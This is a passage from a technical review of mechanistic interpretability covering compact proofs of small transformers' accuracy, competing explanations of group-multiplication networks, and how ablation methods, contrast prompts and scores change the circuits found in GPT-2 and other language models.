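| Shape of the first layer's values | Nearly always the same flat disc |
| How scores depend on the two inputs | Different on average, with overlap |
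| Individual weights | Different even between two networks of the same design |

The pizza formula also leaves out lower-level detail. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling of the angle by listing the MLP block's outputs, which doesn't explain how the block produces them. Two networks that both double the angle could do so in different ways. At a much coarser level of description, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that studies of modular addition regularly find numbers arranged in a circle, so a researcher who looks only for circles would classify most of the networks in these studies as the same.

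Researchers choose the level of description, just as they choose the alignment maps in Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence, but the level isn't arbitrary once they have a particular question to answer. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a transformer will need for a modulus of 1,000, but predicting which sums will go wrong after removing all but one circle requires knowing how the scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

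This complicates the proposal that researchers should split or merge tasks according to the mechanisms they find. Someone who followed it in 2023 could have divided addition modulo 59 into a clock task and a pizza task, and would have had good reason to merge them again in 2025, even though the correct answer to every sum had stayed the same.

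## Proofs that a network's mechanism meets a specification

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how very small transformers work to prove that the models reach a minimum accuracy over a stated range of inputs. The proofs are calculations on the trained weights. In the strictest sense, a mechanism realises a specification if an explanation of its steps is accurate enough to prove that the network meets the specification.

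### Finding the largest of four numbers

The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. Each proof establishes that

share of lists on which the network outputs the largest number ≥ b

where b is a lower bound such as 95%. This statement refers only to lists and outputs, so someone could write it down before training a network.

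The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. The bound is then the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 trained networks. This brute-force proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network, and it would work just as well for a table of stored answers.

Shorter proofs need to use the mechanism. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP block. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its relative attention weight by about 3.4. In the list 43, 41, 40, 42, the relative weights are about 40.8, 3.4, 1 and 11.8, so 43 gets about 71% of the attention.

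Because the head takes a weighted average, the researchers can skip checking most lists. For example, they can replace 43, 41, 40, 42 with two simpler lists, 43, 41, 41, 42 and 43, 40, 40, 42. If position makes no difference, the head's output for the original list is a weighted average of its outputs for the simpler ones. The lead of 43 over any wrong answer is also a weighted average, so if 43 leads on both simpler lists, it leads on the original. All three lists end in 42 because the network's answer is read at the last position, and the number there has its own effect.

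The researchers therefore need to check only lists whose first three places contain just the largest number and copies of one smaller number. Position has a slight effect in the real networks, so they assume the worst order for those three places.

With only the numbers 0 and 1, there are 16 lists of four numbers but eight cases. One case is the list of all zeros. In the others, the largest number is 1. If the last number is also 1, the first three can contain zero to three 0s, which gives four cases. If the last number is 0, at least one of the first three must be 1, which gives three more. In general, there are 1 + 4m + 2m² cases in which the largest number is m. For the numbers 0 to 63, the total is 178,816 cases, about 1% of the lists.

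The researchers get even shorter proofs by not checking every combination of three numbers. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case in that group. They also replace the head's table of attention scores with a simpler approximation and calculate how large the error could be.

These worst-case assumptions can be more pessimistic than necessary. Suppose two parts of a calculation depend on the same number. They contribute 0 and 10 when it is low, and 10 and 0 when it is high. The total is always 10, but adding each part's worst value gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst values.

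| Proof | Operations per network | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Reduced set of cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof, with the averaging method | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

They tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But within one type of short proof, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple approximation, so a more faithful explanation tended to give a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

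They also tested 604 networks on longer lists or a larger range of numbers. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The proof from the reduced set of cases took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

Such a proof is stricter than ordinary ablation because it must hold even when the unexplained parts take their worst possible values. In the four-unit XOR network, for example, p and q give the right output on all four inputs when r and s are set to zero. But if we know only that r and s are between 0 and 1, p and q guarantee the right output only on the two inputs whose answer is 1, which gives a lower bound of 50% on accuracy.

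### Axioms for a valid interpretation

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose axioms for testing whether each step of an interpretation matches a step in the network, which a bound on accuracy doesn't directly test. They treat the interpretation as a program and divide the network into the same number of steps. One function translates the network's internal values into the program's values, and another translates them back. Each axiom has to hold for all but a small share, ε, of inputs.

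| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's values and the network's translated values, after both have run from the start to a given step |
| Component equivalence | The same values, when the program's step starts from the network's translated values |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program replaces all its steps up to a given one |
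| Component replaceability | The network's final output, before and after the program replaces a single step |

The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors that are small at each step can accumulate. (Palumbo and colleagues also suggest two informal axioms, which they leave for future work.)

The main example is a transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or y)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever y is true. Each formula in the task has ten clauses like "(x or y)" and up to five variables. A separate solver program supplied the correct answers, and the network got 99.76% of the test formulas right.

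Fast methods exist for this problem, but the network seems to check more or less every possibility. Its first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to whether particular choices, out of the 32 possible, make the formula true. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

The parsing step matched the network on every test formula, which puts ε below 0.004% with 95% confidence. For the neurons, the researchers compared two interpretations. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of choices, any of which should activate it. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent choices that reduce a neuron's activity.

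The decision trees described the neurons better than the lists did, with an ε of 18% compared with 31%. But putting the program's values back into the network changed the final answer more often with the trees, with an ε of 1.3% compared with 0.3%. So the interpretation that best predicts the internal values doesn't necessarily best preserve the answers. The 1.3% and 0.3% figures depended on setting each active neuron to a value above the threshold for counting it as active. At the threshold itself, they rose to 25% and 13.5%.

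The results also depend on which values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. It matched perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if those values led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the estimated ε for the second step was 100%.

Like faithfulness scores, the axioms don't refer to the specification. To reach a conclusion about it, a researcher also needs to know how often the program itself is wrong. If that share is δ, and the program and network disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, then

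network accuracy ≥ 1 − ε − δ

For the full program with the simple lists, ε was 0.29%. If that program were right about every formula, the network would be right about at least 99.71% of them. This conclusion would hold with only 95% confidence, because it relies on a sample. In a compact proof, researchers calculate the possible difference from the weights, so the bound covers every input in the range.

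### Two explanations of group multiplication

Compact proofs have also helped clarify a dispute between two groups of researchers who explained the same kind of network differently.

The task is to combine two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle with the same effect. The order of the shuffles matters. With four cards, swapping the first and third turns 1234 into 3214, and then reversing the order gives 4123, but reversing first and then swapping gives 2341. There are 120 shuffles of five cards and 14,400 ordered pairs, each with one correct answer. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles the group S₅ and combining them group multiplication.

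Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. It then gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where ρ(a) is the matrix for shuffle a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels the effect of a and b. The product is then the matrix for "no change", which has the highest possible score. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

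The evidence for this looked strong. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the main network's logits, and using only that part of the logits reduced the network's loss by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They found neurons that respond to cosets. In the main example, a coset is a set of shuffles that all move the same card to the same position.

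Suppose a neuron helps to detect whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to position 5. Card 1 ends up there if these two positions are the same. The neuron adds a number for each of these two positions, with opposite signs, so the numbers cancel exactly when the positions match. If they don't cancel, the neuron or a partner with reversed signs becomes active and favours answers that put card 1 elsewhere. The 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any shuffle.

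Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their explanation too. They also replaced the neurons' activation function, which removes negative values, with one that makes them positive. The loss fell, which their explanation predicts but the matrix explanation doesn't.

### Testing the explanations by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier studies had missed. One set of matrices acts on five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges the points the same way its shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points, so a complete circuit of this kind needs at least 25 neurons.

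This implies both earlier observations, that each neuron uses a single set of matrices and that its values are constant on cosets. Neither observation alone shows how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the idealized network. Its symmetry makes this lead the same for every pair of shuffles, so one run is enough.
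3. Calculate from the weights how much the real network could differ from the idealized one.
4. Count a pair as correct only if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step uses the real weights. An inaccurate idealized network only makes the possible difference larger and the bound weaker.

They trained 100 networks on S₅. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% in 2.2 seconds per network. Proofs based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bounds were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45 networks deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

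Proofs based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix explanation, which leaves the matrix multiplication step as a black box.

A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how researchers turn an informal explanation into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions about the coset explanation. The evidence from interventions was weak too. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation couldn't hold, the effects were in the same direction as before.

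Throughout the dispute, everyone agreed on which answers were correct, and even the networks with a bound of 0% met the specification. The mechanism explains why a network meets it, and only about half of the networks had an explanation good enough to prove that they meet the specification.

Later work has moved from studying finished networks to studying training. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses how networks learn to use the matrices, and credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset accounts.

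### Why proofs are hard to extend

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP blocks, which are much harder to summarize. *Modular addition without black-boxes* analyzed the MLP block in the pizza networks by showing how its neurons double the angle. Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. That area is ⅔cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. This made it possible to bound the block's error without running every input. The bound applies only to that block's output, so it doesn't guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

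Someone also has to write a new proof strategy for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal values at many layers with one set of features. The possible error after layer l is

E_l ≤ K × E_(l−1) + d_l

where K limits how much the layer can magnify earlier errors and d_l is the new error that the layer adds. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1. After ten layers the limit is 102.3, although the new errors add up to only 1. For a small language model that writes stories, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP blocks but not for the whole model.

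Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty within a single attention head. When they approximated each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is pursuing estimates of this kind. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success for networks with random weights, which haven't learned any task. Trained networks are harder to estimate this way. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks with exact rules. ARC's researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random sampling on the 432-parameter network with the same amount of computation.

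Most of what people want from language models has no formal specification, so better proof methods alone wouldn't be enough to verify it. Researchers can still prove that an explanation stays close to the model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, present algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate an upper limit on how far simpler stand-ins for parts of a language model could depart from the original when someone rewords the input. They reduced this limit by about 90% by retraining one stand-in for GPT-2.

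GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym. They took this as a sign that the model is fragile, but a change is a mistake only if the two sentences should continue the same way.

Even when a proof shows that a network meets a specification, other explanations of the network's mechanism may also work. Gross and colleagues proved bounds for the same network in many ways, from brute force to short proofs that use most of the mechanism. Comparing the lengths of proofs and the tightness of their bounds can show that one explanation is better than another, as it did for group multiplication. But two different explanations could still give equally short proofs of the same bound.

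## How prompts, interventions and scores shape the circuit that is found

Researchers can't yet write compact proofs for whole language models, so they test circuits by experiment. To do this, they choose a range of prompts, a contrasting prompt for each one, a way to ablate components, a score and a limit on the circuit's size.

Researchers include some of these choices in their definitions of a task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a task as a dataset together with a score. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists a range of prompts, a rule for the correct answers and a measure of success, and adds that each prompt needs a replacement to use in patching.

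### Five choices in one task

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each choice changes the question that the experiment answers:

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Range of prompts | "Mary" always comes first: how does the model find the name in this word order? | Either name comes first: which parts help on average? |
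| Contrasting prompt | Three unrelated names: which parts respond to a repeated name? | Second "John" changed to "Mary": which parts depend on who is repeated? |
| Ablation | Zero: which parts does the model need to output the right name at all? | Average over similar sentences: which parts pick the name, given that the model will output one? |
| Score | Logit difference: which parts favour "Mary" over "John"? | Probability: which parts favour "Mary" over every other word? |
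| Size limit | 1% of connections: which few parts do most of the work? | 50% of connections: what else contributes? |

If a head signals only that some name has occurred twice, a contrast sentence with three unrelated names would reveal it, because no name repeats there. If the contrast sentence instead changes the second "John" to "Mary", a name repeats in both sentences, so the head gives the same signal in both and patching it has no effect.

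Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation keeps the information that the next word should be a name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) therefore recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if the goal is only to learn how the model picks the name. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think zero is a neutral value for a component.

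The choice of score can also hide components. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference between them, but it makes "Mary" more probable relative to words such as "the".

### How much the choices matter

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of creating the contrasting run. One swaps a key word for a similar one, and the other adds random noise to the word's encoding. On indirect object identification, with probability as the score, swapping detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. Adding noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. Every head that either method detected was in the published circuit, so the methods found different incomplete versions of it.

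The difference was more serious for factual recall. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL completes sentences like "The Eiffel Tower is in" mainly with its early and middle MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in these blocks' measured effect around layer 16 with noise, but not when they replaced "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"; the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model's internal values outside their normal range and disrupts its mechanisms. For instance, head 0.10 normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but with noise it appeared to harm performance. They recommend swapping words and using the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

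Miller and colleagues then tested the published circuit for indirect object identification, varying one choice at a time. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of specific connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and reported a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they patched in values from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated at every word position. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

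A circuit's score also depends on whether results are averaged across prompts before or after the circuit is compared with the full model. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80% of the model's performance. If the percentage is instead calculated for each prompt, the circuit recovers 50% on the first and 200% on the second, which average to 125%. The original study averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they averaged the percentages.

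These results might only show that some tests are worse than others, so Miller and colleagues checked whether there is always one right circuit to recover. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one of the transformer's connections only to tell positions apart. Position information is the same for every input, so patching the connection from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys that information. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching, even though the network's workings are fully known.

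An earlier study tested three automatic methods on this network and concluded that they failed to recover the whole circuit. The methods relied on patching, but the study compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then compared the results of all three with the patching circuit. All three recovered it perfectly.

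### Published circuits under harder tests

An average score can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits perform worst. The circuits were for indirect object identification, a "greater-than" task and a "docstring" task. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. In the docstring task, a small transformer has to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

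They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 contrasting prompts, and used KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. KL divergence is 0 if the two match exactly.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Worst divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

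The worst prompts for indirect object identification often involved someone giving a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The greater-than circuit was more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

Some of the failures are due to the contrasting prompt rather than the original one. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the contrasting prompt was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" although the word didn't appear in the original prompt. In the original datasets, each prompt had a closely matched contrast, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any pairing, so the two prompts could differ in more respects. This makes their test harder, as does its focus on the worst cases.

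Shi and colleagues asked what an ideal circuit would have to do and turned the answer into statistical tests. The three strictest are:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

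Two circuits that researchers had compiled into networks by hand passed all three tests, but the circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than failed all of them. The indirect object identification circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24% of prompts, and the greater-than circuit did so on 7%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about 50% from the second without making either less faithful.

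These circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But when Shi and colleagues patched in values from contrasting prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This strange result disappeared when they used zero ablation instead.

### Variation between samples

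Researchers can also get different circuits without changing any of the five choices, because they use a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's importance as an average estimated from such a sample. In GPT-2 small, they calculated each connection's exact effect for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a common method that estimates these effects quickly.

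They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections with that overlap would share about 14. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

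Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, Méloux and colleagues first found a circuit with 28 connections. They then combined the scores across prompts by their median instead of their sum, and patched from contrasting prompts instead of using averages. The new circuit had ten connections, only three of which were in the first, so the overlap was 0.086. Part of this low overlap is due to the difference in size, because the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The two circuits still matched the model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts.

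Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average circuit overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. They also recommend varying the intervention. When they intervened with noise, the circuit they found changed with the noise's strength. They interpret this as a change in the question, from which parts of the model respond to small deviations to which respond to large ones.

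### An attempt at fixed standards

The benchmark MIB tries to make results comparable by fixing many of these choices in advance. It pairs each prompt with set contrasting prompts and evaluates every circuit with the same scores. Mueller and colleagues, who created MIB, acknowledge that the contrasting input "defines the task to a large extent" and that the score defines it too.

They noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the components that help a model do a task, and others wanted every component that affects the result, including those that make it worse. MIB therefore has two scores. Both use the faithfulness f of a method's circuits at many sizes, so that no single size limit decides the result:

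CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A circuit's size is the share of the model's connections it keeps. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD (circuit-model distance) means that they behave like the full model. If faithfulness is 1.2 at every size, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is 0.2. If faithfulness is 1 at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. The first set of circuits is better by CPR and the second by CMD.

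In 2025, a public competition invited other researchers to submit circuits to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three teams did. Averaging several methods' scores for each connection worked well, as did discarding connections that seemed helpful in some samples of the data and harmful in others.

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a method that averaged four others had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. CMD is always at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 1.43, so the two scores must have come from different circuits, even though the method, model and prompts were the same.

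Fixed standards also favour methods that use the same intervention as the test. MIB scores circuits by patching in activations from contrasting prompts. On one task and model, a fast search method had a circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) of 0.03 when it also used contrasting prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. But on a network trained to contain a known circuit for the same task, searching with averages did slightly better, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery.

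*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

### Two interventions on the same neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Starting from this result, Ömer Tekin Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines how many neurons such a change requires and whether different ones could produce it. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which made it possible to test all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of each group.

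In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin, the right option's logit minus the wrong one's, by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased questions and reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

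Zeroing these neurons shows that the model needs their signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contains anything about a particular country. When Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less. Their values were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 and varying by only about 0.12 between questions. Swapping values tests whether the signal differs between questions in a way that affects the answer. Zeroing doesn't test this, even when the result is compared with zeroing random neurons.

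The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz ran the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Yavuz tested each model only on questions it could normally answer.

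| Model | Questions | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped answers that two non-overlapping subsets could each flip | Smallest subset that flipped an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons, depending on the question |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Intervening on random neurons never flipped an answer. The models' generated text began with the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) on nine, nine and eight questions respectively.

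Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with an original margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. A small margin is easier to reverse, so more subsets can do it. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls this finding exploratory.

Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%, so part of the effect is general disruption that doesn't depend on information about Simba. After a review of the study, Yavuz stopped counting exact ties as flips and left out questions that the full group didn't flip. These scoring changes reduced the number of Qwen questions with non-overlapping subsets from four to three.

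Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale. Each model had at most 11 two-step questions, and none was larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The selection method favoured neurons that matter individually, so it may have missed some that matter only in combination, and each question had only one random group for comparison. Yavuz intervened only at the last token and identified non-overlapping subsets from logits without checking the generated text. Low numerical precision in the second study could have hidden small interactions. A subset that suffices within a chosen group of 12 isn't the model's whole circuit, and Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

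### Whether a circuit is evidence about its task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". On this reading, a circuit can't be independent evidence about the task, because the researcher defined part of the task by choosing the ablation method. For example, circuits found with mean ablation tend to leave out the mechanism that decides to output a name, so a researcher who uses mean ablation can't cite the resulting circuit to show that deciding to output a name isn't part of the task.

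Alternatively, researchers can treat the choice of prompts, interventions and scores as an ordinary measurement choice, which they can state and vary. A city's population depends on where its boundary is drawn, but once the boundary is fixed, the count is still a fact about the city. The network that counts "x"s supports this comparison, because the automatic methods recovered the right circuit once the test used the same intervention as the search.

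There is similar evidence from trained models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how a protein model detects repeated sequences, using several kinds of contrasting input. The choice of contrast affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. The smallest circuits lay largely inside the others and remained faithful when tested with other contrasts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight choices on one task in one model. The resulting circuits differed considerably, with an instability score of 0.27, but less than random circuits of the same size, which scored 0.42.

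These choices still matter when a paper declares them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by patching and then tested some of them with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92. The study therefore used the same intervention throughout its comparisons of circuit size, and it doesn't claim that its circuits work with everything else set to zero.

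The measurement reading seems better, because Miller and colleagues use "task" more broadly than a task specification requires. The range of prompts and the score help specify the task, since they determine which sentences count and whether "Mary" has to score higher than only "John" or every other word. But switching from zero to mean ablation changes which parts of the mechanism the researcher is looking for, without changing the correct answer to any prompt. The choices also don't settle in advance what the researcher will find. Wang and colleagues decided to study how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but this didn't guarantee that they would find heads that detect repetition.

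Neither reading explains why circuits can change when the question stays the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that one automatic method found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer changed. Another method's results depended on which names appeared in the prompts, even though the choice of names has no bearing on how to identify an indirect object. Such differences might come from errors that more data or better methods would reduce, or the model might contain several circuits that pass the test. Méloux and colleagues say their measurements of instability can't distinguish between these explanations.

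## Experiments on whether one task has one circuit

When two searches for a circuit on the same task return different results, the model may have several mechanisms, or the searches may have kept different connections from a single mechanism. Comparing the lists of connections doesn't show which explanation is right, since even a tiny XOR network can have dozens of perfect circuits. A better test is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and run it on another. Two studies from 2026 used this test and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

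### Circuits for different versions of a task

Rai and colleagues studied four tasks in GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 32 versions of the tasks, changing the number of names or objects, the word order, the position of the answer or the kind of words. For each version, they used 600 prompts to estimate how much each connection in the model contributed to the right answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

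They then compared versions in pairs. Let C₁ and C₂ be the circuits found on versions 1 and 2, and let f(C, 2) be a circuit's faithfulness on test prompts from version 2. The shortfall of C₁ on version 2 is

f(C₂, 2) − f(C₁, 2)

A single circuit's faithfulness varies with the sample of test prompts, so the researchers drew repeated samples to estimate this variation. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than 95% of the differences produced by sampling alone. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points. They excluded combinations where the model was too inaccurate at the task, so the addition results come only from Llama.

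| Task | Example | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | "The pen is in box A, the cup is in box B. Box A contains the" (pen) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" (60) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | "Ann Bob Cal Dee Ann Bob Cal" (Dee) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
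| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of its prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and end with a question about one box. In Qwen, the first-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.27 on prompts about the eighth box, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on prompts about the first box, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80. Rai and colleagues say a one-way transfer like this could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap.

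They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one from each model, compare IOI circuits before and after names were replaced with labels such as "Person X". In those three pairs and one entity binding pair, neither circuit's faithfulness on the other version was above 0.79.

The other three pairs are less convincing. In one, Qwen's eighth-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on prompts about the third box. This counts as a failure because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. In each of the other two, one of the failed transfers still had a faithfulness above 0.9.

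Whether two versions belong to the same task also depends on the specification. One set of IOI prompts is passive and ends with words such as "John was given a drink by". The right answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver, not the indirect object. The passive prompts are therefore a different task if the specification is "output the indirect object", but the same task if it is "output the name that occurs only once". In GPT-2 small, the circuits found on active sentences transferred to the passive ones, which fits the broader specification better, but the passive circuit didn't transfer to the active ones.

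### One circuit for two tasks

The usual search returns a single circuit however many mechanisms the prompts involve. To show this, Rai and colleagues combined prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and looked for one circuit. These are the faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
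|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
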